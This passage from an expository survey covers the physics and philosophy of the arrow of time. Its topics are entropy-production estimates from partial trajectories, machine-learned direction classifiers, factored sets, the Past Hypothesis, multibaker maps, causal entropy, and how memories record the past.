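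A single run may not reveal its direction even when the average dissipation is large. Feng and Crooks measure the average information one run gives about its direction, which cannot exceed 1 bit because there are only two possible directions. They imagine a hairpin that tangles in 10% of pulls, dissipating 150 kT each time, while the other pulls dissipate about 0.2 kT. The dissipation averaged over unfolding and refolding is 7.8 kT, but one run gives only about 0.14 bits on average. The rare tangles raise the average dissipation and provide overwhelming evidence of direction, but the direction of most runs is nearly impossible to tell.

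### What a partial view hides

Suppose the observer of the ring can see only whether the particle is in A. Every visit to A lasts one step, and the lengths of the absences are independent because the particle always restarts from the same state. A list of such lengths has the same statistics in either order, so the record is exactly reversible. The observer cannot tell which way the record runs in time, however much data they collect, although the particle still produces 0.34 nats of entropy per step.

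The record contains evidence of the drive because the drive changes how long absences last. With equal probabilities in both directions, 50% of absences would last one step and 25% would last two. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, 42% would last one step and 37% would last two. An observer who knows that the ring has three states can work out that the two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and therefore how much entropy each step produces, but not which probability belongs to which direction.

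A record with only two values can be irreversible. *Cochaperones convey the energy of ATP hydrolysis for directional action of Hsp90* tested whether direction can be detected in single-molecule data by using laser triggering to create a loop of four states with only two signal levels. A long high signal was followed by a long low one, then a short high one and a short low one. A low signal that follows a long high one is therefore usually long in the forward recording and short in the reversed one.

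Merging states never increases the divergence between forward and reversed statistics. The total divergence equals the visible part plus the average divergence of the hidden details given what is visible, and neither part can be negative. The irreversibility of a partial record is therefore a lower bound on entropy production. Seifert adds that this holds only if reversing the full path and then hiding details gives the same record as hiding the details and then reversing it.

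How much of the entropy production an observer can recover depends more on what they see than on how much they see. An observer of the ring who sees only the crossings between A and B, but records their direction, can still recover all of it. Each net clockwise lap contributes 3 × 0.85 = 2.54 nats, and there is one net lap per 7.5 steps on average, which gives the full 0.34 nats per step. Seifert describes the general result that, on a single cycle, the directed crossings of one link are enough to recover all the entropy production. A network with several cycles requires at least one link from each fundamental cycle.

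### Longer patterns and waiting times

Roldán and Parrondo (2010), in *Estimating dissipation from single stationary trajectories*, look for hidden irreversibility in longer patterns. For blocks of n readings, they calculate

Dₙ = Σ p(x₁, …, xₙ) ln [p(x₁, …, xₙ) / p(xₙ, …, x₁)]

The increase from Dₙ₋₁ to Dₙ approaches the full irreversibility per reading as the blocks get longer. The test case is a flashing ratchet, in which a particle moves among three positions in a lopsided energy landscape that switches on and off. When an opposing force is tuned so that the particle has no average motion, pairs of successive positions are perfectly reversible, but blocks of three show that the system is out of equilibrium.

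With 10 million steps and blocks of up to nine positions, the estimates had the right order of magnitude but stayed below the true dissipation. A separate calculation showed that most of the shortfall came from observing only the positions and not the landscape, rather than from estimation errors. If the landscape switches extremely fast, the positions become exactly reversible while the dissipation continues. With long blocks, some sequences occur but their reversals never do. Their estimated log-ratios would be infinite, so Roldán and Parrondo had to leave them out.

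The time between events can carry information that their order does not. *Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents* (Martínez, Bisker and colleagues, 2018) splits irreversibility into a part from the sequence of states and a part from the waiting times. For example, a particle may jump up and down equally often but wait longer before jumping up. The paper presents such a difference as a sign of hidden dissipation.

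In a comment on that paper, Hartich and Godec (2021) constructed a counterexample. A molecular motor in equilibrium steps along two axes, and steps along one of them pass through an invisible intermediate state. The waiting times before the two kinds of step differ, and the formula gives an entropy production of 1.5 when the true value is zero. While the motor is invisible, the observer's log shows its last visible position. A log made the same way from the reversed film would instead show the position that came next in the original, so Seifert's condition fails. The log is irreversible only because of how it was recorded. Hartich and Godec accept a variant of the method that also accounts for the previous position.

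Ordinary measurement error is less of a problem. *Thermodynamic inference from noisy single-molecule time series* (2026) proves that reading errors and limited time resolution cannot create irreversibility, so estimates from blocks of noisy readings remain lower bounds on entropy production. This result applies to the true probabilities of the noisy record, and a short recording may give a poor estimate of them.

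If a system shows only two states, the regularity of its waiting times can still give a lower bound on entropy production. In *Estimating entropy production from waiting time distributions*, Skinner and Dunkel (2021) searched over hidden networks for the lowest entropy production that could give a certain variance in waiting times. They applied the resulting curve to the times that cows spend lying down and inferred that a cow uses at least 2.4 × 10⁻²¹ Calories per hour in deciding whether to lie or stand, which they acknowledge is a significant underestimate. The method bounds only the amount of entropy produced, so it can give a positive bound for a record with no visible direction in time.

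The thermodynamic uncertainty relation gives another lower bound on entropy production, based on the mean and variance of any net flow. For swimming sperm, this bound is about 100 k_B per second, around five orders of magnitude below what researchers expect from friction with the fluid. A bound based on waiting times between observed transitions was conjectured to be always at least as tight. Seifert described this conjecture as unproved, and *Waiting-time based entropy estimators in continuous space without Markovian events* (2026) cites counterexamples published that year.

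### Irreversibility shared among parts

In a system with many parts, the evidence for time's direction may lie in combinations of variables. *Decomposing the local arrow of time in interacting systems* (Lynn, Holmes and colleagues, 2021) divides the irreversibility of single transitions into contributions from individual variables, pairs, triplets and larger groups. The contribution of pairs is the irreversibility of the least irreversible system that matches all the observed pairwise statistics, minus the contribution of individual variables. Each further contribution is zero or positive. The method requires that only one variable changes at a time.

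A single two-valued variable contributes nothing to the irreversibility, because in a steady state it must switch on as often as it switches off. Lynn and colleagues illustrate the contributions of pairs and triplets with two randomly flipping inputs and an output that follows them with a delay and occasional errors. If the output copies one input, all the irreversibility comes from pairs. If it is the XOR of the inputs, every pair looks reversible, and the direction of time can be detected only from all three variables together. For AND and OR, pairs and triplets contribute nearly equal amounts.

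Recordings of 53 neurons in a salamander's retina were analysed in groups of five. About two-thirds of the groups were significantly irreversible, and pairs contributed 66–74% of the irreversibility. The groups were more irreversible when the retina responded to a randomly moving bar than when it responded to a natural film. The bar's motion was statistically the same in both directions of time, so the direction in the neurons' activity did not come from the images.

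*Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) describes later work that measures the irreversibility of pairs and triplets of brain regions in the auditory system. Such measurements reveal little about energy use, because the recordings leave out the details that account for nearly all of the entropy production. Seifert cites an estimate of around 0.1k per second for the entropy production of human brain activity, whereas a brain that uses 20 watts produces about 5 × 10²¹k per second.

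### Networks that learn the direction

The logistic formula also sets a limit on how well any algorithm can play the guessing game. Seif, Hafezi and Jarzynski (2019), in *Machine learning the thermodynamic arrow of time*, trained neural networks on simulated films labelled as forward or backward, without giving them the formula. They simulated a particle in a moving trap and a ring of ten spins, each pointing up or down, at three temperatures:

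| Simulated system | Best possible accuracy | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Particle in a moving trap | 84% | 84% |
| Spins in a changing magnetic field | 81%, 63%, 58% | 80%, 61%, 57% |
| Spins with a changing coupling | 89%, 60%, 56% | 89%, 59%, 54% |

Accuracy falls at higher temperatures because thermal fluctuations make the two kinds of film more alike. The networks' output probabilities were also close to the formula's. In the first two systems, the work is a weighted sum of the recorded values, so a simple logistic regression could learn it. When the coupling changes, the work depends on products of neighbouring spins, and the same regression was only 67%, 50% and 50% accurate. Approaching the limit required a convolutional network, which can combine neighbouring values.

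To see what the networks had learned, Seif and colleagues trained simpler ones on two summary quantities, the total magnetisation and the correlation between neighbours. The simpler networks relied on the magnetisation when the field changed and on the correlation when the coupling changed, which is the quantity that determines the work in each case. But when the process was highly irreversible, a network could succeed by using other visible differences, without learning about work. High accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the underlying physics.

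*Machine learning the arrow of time in solid-state spins* (Meng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to experimental data from ten quantum spins in a diamond. In the forward runs, heat flowed from nine nuclear spins to a colder electron spin, with measurements after each step. A convolutional network correctly classified about 92% of the runs as forward or backward. A clustering algorithm given no labels separated the two directions with 90.6% accuracy, although clustering alone cannot identify the forward group. On simulated runs without intermediate measurements, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

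The reverse runs started from the mixed state in which the forward runs ended, so average energies hardly changed during the reverse runs. The algorithms were therefore distinguishing films in which heat flows from films in which little happens, rather than distinguishing a film from its own reversal. The algorithms' accuracy depends on how Meng and colleagues prepared the starting states as well as on the direction of time.

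## Macrostates and low-entropy boundary conditions

Each of these methods relies on an independence that holds at the start of a process but not at its end. Noise is independent of the cause but not of the effect, and Janzing's particles are independent only before they meet the system. The laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse, so they cannot be the source of this asymmetry.

Interventions do not supply temporal order either. Heitmann (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*, retells Reichenbach's example of a ball that flies through points A, B and C. We conclude that a racket at B changes only the flight from B to C because we hold the flight from A to B fixed. If we hold the flight from B to C fixed instead, the same laws give a different flight from A to B.

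### The objection to factored sets

A critic in the online debate about Garrabrant's factored sets raised a problem with reversible systems. In such a system, the initial state already contains all the randomness and the final state determines the initial one, so the final state should factorise as well as the initial state does. Physicists usually get a direction of time by taking an improbable macrostate as the start, but Garrabrant's framework has no such step.

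Garrabrant answered that the probabilities can differ between the two ends even if the rules do not. His example has two cells, X and Y. At each step, X stays the same and Y becomes X xor Y. Suppose that at time 0 the cells are independent and equal 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. One step later, they have the same joint probabilities as the two ends of the noisy line, so they are dependent. The cells can therefore serve as factors at time 0 but not at time 1.

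This identifies a special moment, but not a direction. Applying the rule twice restores the original cells, so the states at times −1 and 1 are the same, and the cells are dependent at both times. Someone who has only the states at times 0 and 1 has to assume that the special moment comes first.

The example also shows how entropy can rise under a reversible rule. The joint entropy of the two cells is 1.60 bits at every step, because the rule never loses information. The entropies of the separate cells add up to 1.60 bits at time 0 and 1.84 bits at time 1. An observer who records each cell but not the correlation between them sees an increase of 0.24 bits.

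The critic also pointed out that a large system eventually becomes a "soup" in which nothing seems correlated. Suppose each starting cell equals 1 with probability 0.2, and two late cells are each the xor of 15 starting cells, five of them shared. The correlation between the late cells is about 0.00004, which would take roughly three billion samples to detect. Garrabrant replied that such independences are only approximate. With unlimited data an analyst could still find time 0, but with any realistic dataset the late state would also seem to consist of independent parts.

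Garrabrant added that his framework does contain macrostates, because single cells are coarse descriptions of the grid and, as in the Game of Life, have a temporal order that complete grids lack. This answers part of the objection. The rest concerns the boundary condition, where the assumption that the starting cells are independent plays the role of a low-entropy start in physics.

### One hundred particles in a box

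Suppose a box has two halves and contains 100 numbered particles. A microstate specifies which half each particle is in, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, microstates. An observer who can only count the particles on the left sees a macrostate. Replacing microstates with such counts is called coarse-graining. The Boltzmann entropy of a macrostate is the logarithm of the number of microstates in it. The entropy is 0 bits for a count of 100, which only one microstate produces, 93.5 bits for a count of 60, and 96.3 bits for a count of 50.

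Heitmann describes a typical way to coarse-grain a real gas, which has around 10²³ molecules. Physicists divide the possible positions and momenta of one molecule into small cells and count the molecules in each cell. The cells must be too small for human senses to resolve but large enough to hold many molecules, since a single molecule has no temperature or pressure.

Now one randomly chosen particle switches sides at each step. If 60 particles are on the left, the next count is 59 with probability 0.6 and 61 with probability 0.4. The expected count is 59.8, so entropy will probably rise.

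The same calculation works backwards because at equilibrium all microstates are equally likely and any switch is as likely as its reversal, so a sequence of microstates is equally probable in either order. The expected count one step before a count of 60 is therefore also 59.8. The count of 60 is a local peak with probability 0.36 and a local trough with probability 0.16. It lies on a falling stretch or a rising stretch with probability 0.24 each, so the observer has no reason to prefer either direction.

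Knowledge of a special state at one end removes this symmetry:

| Known besides the present count of 60 | Expected count one step earlier | Expected count one step later |
|---|---|---|
| The box is at equilibrium | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| All 100 were on the left 80 steps ago | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| All 100 will be on the left 80 steps from now | 59.8 | 60.2 |

The switching rule is the same in all three rows. At equilibrium, all 100 particles are on the left only about once in 10³⁰ steps, so a strong and lasting trend in the count is good reason to suspect a special boundary state.

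### The Past Hypothesis

Heitmann applies the same reasoning to a sealed flask of half-melted ice cubes in water. If we give equal probability to every microstate compatible with what we see, we correctly predict that the ice will melt further. But the calculation also implies that the ice was more melted an hour ago, which is almost certainly false. The usual remedy is to give equal probability to every microstate compatible with the macrostate when somebody put the ice in the flask, and calculate forwards from there.

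The Past Hypothesis, which the philosopher David Albert named, is the assumption that the universe as a whole was in a low-entropy macrostate shortly after the Big Bang. Without it, assigning equal probabilities to all microstates compatible with the present macrostate would make it overwhelmingly likely that fossils and photographs had formed by chance out of greater disorder.

*Taming Entanglement* (2025) describes the common view that the familiar time asymmetries come from a time-symmetric probability distribution over the histories that the laws allow, combined with the Past Hypothesis, which applies to only one end of those histories. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) adds that this reasoning has succeeded for closed systems within the universe, so extending it to the whole universe is a further assumption.

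Philosophers disagree about whether observation can support the Past Hypothesis. Astronomers infer a hot, smooth early universe from the cosmic microwave background. Albert argues that such evidence is trustworthy only if the Past Hypothesis is true, so physicists have to postulate it. David Wallace thinks that physicists need to postulate only a simple probability distribution over the initial microstates, and can then infer the low-entropy macrostate from the evidence.

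A low-entropy start may also be too weak an assumption. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, object that the argument from a special starting state "only works once". Suppose the box starts with all 100 particles on the left and reaches a count of 75 about 34 steps later. The low starting entropy explains the fall so far, but does not by itself exclude a return to 80. To expect a further fall, we also need the next choice of particle to be unrelated to the arrangement produced by earlier choices. In the box, this independence is part of the rule, but in a deterministic world it has to come from the initial state.

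### Causal multibaker maps

In 2024 the same two researchers constructed a family of models, called causal multibaker maps, in which the initial state does provide this independence. The maps extend the deterministic models of Altaner and Vollmer to several interacting systems. Each system has a coarse state that an observer can see and an infinite row of digits that the observer cannot. These digits act as random outcomes fixed before the start.

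Every event has two stages, both deterministic and reversible. First, the row of digits shifts one place, which brings a new digit to the centre. Then a one-to-one rule changes the coarse state and the central digit together. The choice of rule may depend on the coarse states of other systems. All the randomness is in the initial distribution, where all digit values are equally likely and the digits are independent of one another and of the coarse states.

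In one example of these maps, a walker moves along a line. Each digit is −1, 0 or 1, and each event adds the central digit to the walker's position and leaves the digit unchanged. The rule is one-to-one, because subtracting the digit recovers the old position. If the walker starts at 0, the entropy of its position is 1.58 bits after one step and 2.20 bits after two. The joint entropy of the position and the two digits is 3.17 bits throughout.

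The coarse states have the Markov property (the next state depends on the past only through the present one) because each event uses a digit that no earlier event has touched. With several systems, the same argument gives a causal graph with arrows running to each new state from the states that influenced it. Suppose a second system copies the walker's position after the first step and never interacts with it again. The copy and the walker's later position are correlated, but they are independent given the position at the time of copying, which is their common cause and lies in the past.

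The process has no such simple law in reverse. Going forwards, the rule for a single event always gives each of the three possible moves probability ⅓, but the backward probabilities depend on everything that has happened since the start. For example, a walker now at position 1 must have come from 0 if it has taken one step, but came from 0 with probability ½ if it has taken two. In reverse, the walker returns to 0 because the used digits are correlated with its position. If we replaced them with fresh digits and ran the same rule backwards, the walker's possible positions would spread out further instead.

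The arrow therefore points away from the moment when the digits are independent. The initial distribution can be smooth rather than exactly uniform, because digits further along the row describe ever finer details of the initial microstate, and a smooth distribution looks nearly flat at a fine enough scale. After enough steps, the digits coming to the centre are effectively uniform. The same holds backward in time, so a smooth distribution at one moment produces two arrows that point away from that moment, though the direction may be unclear near it.

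These maps are a fuller answer to the critic of factored sets than the two-cell example. If the starting digits are the factors, the history of the walker's position gains one factor at each step, even though the history of the complete microstate gains none. The critic's worry remains valid at equilibrium. If the line is replaced by a ring of three positions and the walker is equally likely to start at any of them, its new position is independent of the digit that moved it. The final state then factorises just as the initial one does, so the direction of time can't be inferred.

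The maps also separate causal structure from rising entropy. Take two bits that never interact, each equal to 1 with probability 0.2. Each has 0.72 bits of entropy, and together they have 1.44. Suppose they later become two fair bits that agree 80% of the time. Each then has 1 bit of entropy, and together they have 1.72. The second law allows this change because every entropy has risen, but the causal graph forbids it because two systems that neither interact nor share an influence cannot become correlated. The researchers therefore treat the causal arrow as more basic than the thermodynamic one.

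The construction proves that reversible laws can produce a causal arrow, but not that the laws of physics do so. Ebtekar and Hutter choose the coarse states and the division into systems so that the Markov property holds exactly. For real systems, they describe it as an open problem to say when a coarse-graining is even approximately Markovian. The graph also has a causal meaning only for subsystems, where an intervention can represent an influence from outside. Nothing outside the universe can intervene on it, so for the universe as a whole the graph describes only probabilities.

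### Rebuilding a causal graph from the Past Hypothesis

Heitmann tries to derive the causal graph from the physics. The thesis uses a framework by Albert and Barry Loewer, in which the laws, the Past Hypothesis and a uniform distribution over the initial macrostate assign a probability to every statement about macroscopic events. To find out what would have happened if an event A had occurred, we go to the latest moment at which A was still possible. We then calculate probabilities given A and the actual macrostate at that moment.

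Heitmann's example is a table of 700 patients, which gives the percentage who recovered:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 87% | 93% |
| High blood pressure | 69% | 73% |
| All patients | 83% | 78% |

The drug seems harmful within each group but helpful overall. Suppose a nurse measured a patient's blood pressure and found it low, and the patient then took the drug and recovered. The patient could have refused the drug until the last second, when the macrostate already included the low blood pressure. Refusing would therefore have left the blood pressure unchanged, so the drug had no effect on it. But refusing would have raised the chance of recovery from 87% to 93%, so the drug was harmful. Low blood pressure did affect whether patients took the drug, raising the probability from 23% to 76%.

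If the patient took the drug before the measurement, the same table gives the opposite result. The drug then raises the chance of recovery from 78% to 83%, because the benefit of lower blood pressure outweighs a mild toxic effect.

Given a low-entropy past, the calculation explains why causes come before their effects. It takes the order of events as an input, so it cannot recover that order from an undated table. A supposition that required a drastic change to the world might have stopped being possible before the nurse measured the blood pressure, in which case it could affect the earlier reading. Heitmann's result therefore covers only modest, local changes, the kind people can usually make.

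The derivation also supports a weaker version of the causal Markov condition than causal discovery algorithms assume. Heitmann discusses Wesley Salmon's example of a cue ball that may hit two touching billiard balls, placed so that the first can go into a pocket only if the second does too. Even given that the cue ball hits them, whether the first ball is pocketed is correlated with whether the second is. The correlation disappears only if we record the cue ball's exact momentum. Heitmann concludes that the physics guarantees that some set of macroscopic variables satisfies the condition, but not that an analyst has recorded that set.

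### Rovelli and the choice of macrostates

Rovelli (2014), in *Why do we remember the past and not the future?*, suggests that the early universe was not in a special microstate. Entropy depends on the coarse-graining, so the past may have had low entropy only relative to the macroscopic variables through which we interact with the world. Rovelli conjectures that any generic motion of a sufficiently rich system obeys the second law, in either direction of time, for some choice of macroscopic variables.

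The box of particles shows why this is plausible. Suppose the box is at equilibrium with 50 particles on the left, and we call those particles red. The number of red particles on the left starts at 50 and drifts towards 25. The chance of 50 given particles all being on the left is about 1 in 10¹⁵, so for an observer who sees only the red count, the box starts in a state of very low entropy. If we instead use red for the particles that are on the left at the end, this observer sees entropy decrease over time during the same motion.

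Rovelli thinks that a system's physical coupling determines the relevant variables, whatever observers choose or know. The air in a box has one entropy if it pushes on a single piston and another if it pushes on two pistons with filters, one that lets oxygen through and one that lets nitrogen through. In a larger version of the example, a box holds many balls, and every possible group of them has its own small ball that responds only to that group's average position. Relative to at least one of the small balls, the rest of the box has a low-entropy past.

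The improbability remains, however, and now lies in the coupling instead of the microstate. At the moment of painting, only 2⁵⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups of particles, or about one in 10¹⁵, lie wholly on the left. Rovelli answers that life, memory and the gathering of knowledge all need rising entropy, so creatures like us can exist only in subsystems with this kind of special coupling. He compares this to our living in a part of the universe with liquid water.

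That is a reasonable answer to why we observe an arrow of time, but it leaves two gaps. The red particles were also mixed before the moment of painting, so the coupling gives a minimum of entropy, and it gives a direction only if the motion begins there. The proposal also has to explain why fossils, stars and cooling cups of tea all indicate the same direction for the past, even though people and instruments interact with them in very different ways. If Rovelli is right, there is a physical reason why the direction an analyst recovers depends on the recorded variables, as it did for the mixtures V and U.

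### Entropy that rises both ways from a minimum

Other researchers keep the usual variables and change the dynamics. In a finite system, a reversible rule only rearranges the possible states, so the average change in entropy over all of them is exactly zero, and a typical state has no arrow of time. *Time arrow without past hypothesis* (Arrighi, Dowek and Durbec, 2023) avoids this result by letting the system grow without limit.

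A simple rule on whole numbers shows how a reversible process can always end in growth. Even numbers increase by 2, odd numbers above 1 decrease by 2, and 1 becomes 0, so a run looks like …, 5, 3, 1, 0, 2, 4, … Every number eventually grows, whether the rule runs forwards or backwards.

Arrighi and colleagues' main model consists of particles that hop around a ring of nodes. A local reversible rule adds or removes nodes where particles meet in certain patterns. They prove that almost all rings end up growing. They define entropy as the logarithm of the number of rings with the same size and number of particles, and it grows with size. Over a whole run, size and entropy both follow a U-shaped curve. Observers on both sides of the minimum would regard it as being in their past.

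This replaces the Past Hypothesis with an assumption about the laws. Every run still contains a special state of lowest entropy, but the dynamics produce it, so nobody has to postulate it. Sean Carroll and Jennifer Chen had earlier proposed a similar picture for the universe, and Julian Barbour and colleagues had found one in a model of gravitating bodies, although a critic objected that their examples were not typical. The proof by Arrighi and colleagues is rigorous, but it applies to a one-dimensional toy model. Its particles soon mix thoroughly, after which no local observation reveals the arrow of time, even though the ring keeps growing. In simulations, inelastic collisions delayed the mixing.

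### Conditions at both ends of time

If the laws of physics allow a low-entropy state in the past, they also allow one in the future. *On stochastic realism and CP bias in diffractive dissociations* (2026) contrasts the Past Hypothesis with physicist Thomas Gold's picture, in which entropy is low at both the beginning and the end of the universe.

Suppose all 100 particles are on the left at step 0 and again at step 1,000. The expected number on the left falls to about 60 by step 80, stays close to 50 for most of the run and returns to about 60 by step 920. At step 80, the condition at the far end changes the expected number by less than a millionth of a particle, which no realistic experiment could detect. *Two Types of Temporal Symmetry in the Laws of Nature* (2025) makes a similar argument for the universe. With symmetric conditions at both ends, entropy peaks midway, and an arrow of time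 and a causal order appear for observers who are much closer to one end than to the other. Observers near the other end would find the opposite order. The paper does not have to postulate that causes precede their effects.

In quantum systems, boundary conditions can affect causal influence. *Quantum Causal Influence* (Cotler, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines a region A as influencing a region B if an operation on A changes the results of measurements on B. The paper applies this test to a network of quantum operations without assuming a direction of time. An operation has no effect if it can cancel out across one of the boundaries. This happens if the boundary state is maximally mixed, meaning it has the highest possible entropy and stays the same under any reversible operation. A pure boundary state, which has zero entropy, generally prevents this.

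Ordinary quantum mechanics has a definite initial state and no condition on the final one, which is mathematically the same as a maximally mixed final state. Influence therefore runs from the start towards the end. If both boundaries are maximally mixed, no point influences any other. If each boundary is pure in one region and mixed elsewhere, time can run in opposite directions in different parts of the same network. The direction of influence may therefore be local, depending on where the low-entropy boundary lies, though Cotler and colleagues caution that lower entropy at one boundary is not always enough to produce an arrow of time.

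### A causal entropy without an arrow of time

In *The Causal Second Law*, Gyenis (2026) proves a theorem that at first seems to connect causal order directly with entropy. The theorem applies to any science whose descriptions correspond to sets of physical microstates, such as medicine, economics or everyday talk about house fires. The causal entropy of a description is the number of microstates that fit it or, for continuous systems, their volume. A cause C is robust if almost all its microstates evolve into microstates of the effect E within a characteristic time.

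Suppose that a burning match among flammable material robustly leads to a burned-down house. Conservative physical laws preserve the volume of any set of microstates as it evolves, so the microstates that began as burning matches still have the same volume when the house has burned down. Almost all of them lie within the set of burned-down houses. That set must be at least as large, so causal entropy cannot fall from a robust cause to its effect.

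Entropy strictly rises if an effect has several possible causes. For example, either a lit match or a lit lighter can burn down a house, so the set of burned-down houses has to include the results of both. Entropy can rise even if a cause sometimes fails to produce the effect, such as when firefighters arrive in time. If the match and the lighter have equal volumes and each leads to a burned-down house in 51% of cases, the effect still has at least 1.02 times the volume of either cause.

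The proof doesn't determine whether C or E comes first. It works equally well if almost all the microstates of C came from E instead of leading to it. In the box of particles, if all 100 particles are on the left now, the count must be 99 one step later and must also have been 99 one step earlier. A count of 100 fits one arrangement and a count of 99 fits 100 arrangements, so the inequality holds in both directions. If we call the determining state the cause, the count of 100 causes both the earlier 99 and the later one, and entropy falls from the earlier 99 to the 100.

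Gyenis concludes that the theorem gives an asymmetry between cause and effect but no arrow of time. Except in trivial cases, causal entropy never falls in time if and only if causes always come before their effects, so either can be derived by assuming the other. Gyenis therefore doubts arguments that derive the order of cause and effect from thermodynamics, including a recent one by Rovelli, unless they first explain why thermodynamic entropy rises in time. The theorem about initial states that are independent of the laws has the same limitation.

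The result depends on the choice of descriptions too. Gyenis notes that it is easy to construct examples in which the robust regularities all run forwards in time, all run backwards, or are a mixture. Even if all the regularities of thermodynamics run forwards, scientists in another field could divide the same microstates differently and find some that run backwards. Gyenis leaves open how sciences come to have the descriptions they do.

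## Records, memory and the agent inside the system

Most of the observers described so far could see all their data at once, as a table, a film or the states of a grid at several times. An agent inside the system has only its present state, part of which it treats as memory. A person who remembers breakfast followed by a phone call is reading two traces that both exist now.

The forum post *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future* describes an agent with four variables: the state of the world, the agent's observation of it, its internal memory and its action. In a memoryless agent, the internal state depends only on the latest observation. For example, a light-emitting diode lights up when there is a voltage, whatever happened a second earlier. A person's internal state also depends on earlier observations, so it can link past events to future ones.

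Having memories is not enough to put the remembered events in order. Suppose an agent watched many random walkers, and its memory holds each one's position at three moments in three unlabelled columns. The first and third positions are independent given the second, so the agent can identify the middle column but not which of the other two is the earliest. To find the direction, it needs a fact about a starting state. For example, if it knows that every walker started from the same place, the least variable column must be the earliest, because the positions spread out over time. The agent also has to assume that its records are copies of the positions and did not appear by chance.

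### Memories that need a known starting state

*Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* (Wolpert and Kipper, 2024) defines a memory as any physical system whose present state gives information about the outside world at another time, past or future. Some memories work like a computer's. If we know which program a computer is running, we can work out from one part of its memory what other parts held earlier or will hold later. This works equally well in both directions, but it requires knowing everything that could affect the calculation.

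Photographic film, footprints and impact craters work differently, because they depend on the memory's state before the event. Suppose a memory bit flips if an event happens and otherwise stays the same, and the event has probability one half. If the bit started at 0, its present value gives 1 bit of information about the event. If it started at 1 with probability 0.1, its present value gives 0.53 bits. If it was equally likely to start at either value, its present value gives no information about the event.

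Nobody can inspect the starting state now, so the present state has to be good evidence for it. Wolpert and Kipper illustrate this with a line of footprints on a beach. The footprints make it very likely that, before the last high tide, the beach was in a state that waves could smooth, with no pit tens of metres deep. The tide smooths almost any such beach, so the footprints must have appeared since then, and their pattern carries information about whoever walked there. Wolpert and Kipper prove that, under conditions like these, the present pattern is informative by itself.

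The tide turns many possible patterns on the beach into one. A reversible law could not do that to the beach alone, so the waves must gain entropy to compensate for what the beach loses, and the joint entropy of beach and waves rises. In every example Wolpert and Kipper know of, preparing this kind of memory relies on the second law in this way, and they conclude that such memories provide information only about the past.

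The prepared state can be disorderly. If we find stones on a cave floor that spell "Help!", we infer that someone arranged them, because stones that fall from a roof normally land in a random scatter. That scatter is the known starting state, and it has more entropy than the message.

This account differs from an influential one by David Albert and Barry Loewer, who also hold that a record requires a known "ready state". But knowing the ready state seems to require an earlier record, which has a ready state of its own, and so on back in time. Albert and Loewer stop the regress with the Past Hypothesis, which acts as a ready state for the whole universe. Their examples are things that run down, such as melting ice, whose present states limit their possible pasts more than their possible futures. Wolpert and Kipper object that weather does not run down, yet we can know far more about the weather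 five weeks ago than five weeks from now. They therefore look for the asymmetry in how the memory was prepared, not in the thing it records.

They also argue that human memory works like film, partly because it gives us information only about the past. This is weak support, because the theory is meant to explain that same fact. Their comparison with photographs and flash drives is better evidence, since these also store detailed information and need preparation, but the details of how the brain physically stores memories are largely unknown.

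### A counter that never dissipates

Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, argue that memory must follow the direction of rising entropy even if the memory itself is perfectly reversible. They imagine a sealed box with two chambers joined by a narrow gap. A rotor in the gap turns one place forwards when a particle crosses to the right and one place back when a particle crosses to the left. Most of the particles start on the left.

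Suppose the rotor read 0 at the start and reads 12 now. By subtraction, a net 12 particles have crossed to the right. But if someone knew the rotor would read 20 later, the same subtraction would show that a net 8 more will cross. The laws of mechanics do not favour either inference, so the rotor seems to record the future as well as the past.

Mlodinow and Brun answer that a memory must be able to record more than one outcome. A meter programmed in advance with the correct crossings would match the rotor. If the particles started in slightly different positions, the meter would be wrong, but the rotor would still be right and the particles would still even out. If we instead change the particles' positions slightly at the later time and calculate backwards, the particles no longer gather on the left at the start, because almost any change destroys the exact arrangement that led back there.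 No slightly changed history keeps the usual arrow of time, so Mlodinow and Brun do not count the rotor as a memory of the future.

A weakness of this argument is that part of its conclusion comes from how Mlodinow and Brun define memory. In the altered histories, the rotor still counts every crossing correctly, but there is no arrow of time, which they require as a separate condition. Wolpert and Kipper object that this condition makes memory depend on the second law by definition, and so excludes memories like a computer's that work in both directions. Mlodinow and Brun say, fairly, that without an arrow of time it would make no sense to ask whether a memory records the future.

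Their more useful point, about reversible computers, is that a memory doesn't have to be erased to zeros before use. If its bits start in any known pattern, whoever reads them can compare the present pattern with the original to recover what was stored. Erasure is just a common way to make the starting pattern known. Hodson's *Memory as Bayesian inference* follows up their proposal by measuring how informative and reliable such inferences are in one classical and one quantum model.

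### Records of the past and forecasts of the future

Ebtekar and Hutter define records within their causal multibaker maps, reversible models whose hidden digits are independent at the start. A record is a system whose visible state depends on another system's state at some other time, whatever rules govern that other system. In their walker model, for example, the second system is a record because it copies the walker's position between two random steps.

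The copy gives 1.58 bits of information about the walker's position when it was copied and 0.61 bits about its position one step later. Only the first counts as a record, because if the second step instead sent the walker to a completely random place, only the 1.58 bits would remain. After the two systems last interact, each step uses a digit that is independent of the copy, so any memory that supposedly records a later position would be wrong under some rule for the walker. In a reversed film, the walker would seem to drift back to exactly the recorded position without any contact between the systems.

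Ebtekar and Hutter do not derive this from the second law. They consider it fairly trivial that preparing a memory produces entropy, since almost every real process does. They cite Charles Bennett's demonstration that preparing a memory can, in principle, leave total entropy unchanged. Ebtekar had also argued that the second law alone does not explain why we have records of the past but only forecasts of the future.

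The derivation still depends on the digits being independent at the start. If they were independent at the end instead, the same copying device would record what we call the future. An agent that relied on it would notice nothing odd, because it would regard the recorded events as its past. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020) speculates that no agent could deduce from its own learning which way the global arrow of time points.

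*Entropy, biological evolution and the psychological arrow of time* (Heinrich, Knopp and Päs, 2014) suggests that even if physics allowed a memory of the future, evolution would not have given animals one, because it would be less useful than memory of the past. An animal can work out where a falling rock is now from the rock's earlier position alone, but to work it out from the future, it would need the positions of all the fragments after the rock shatters.

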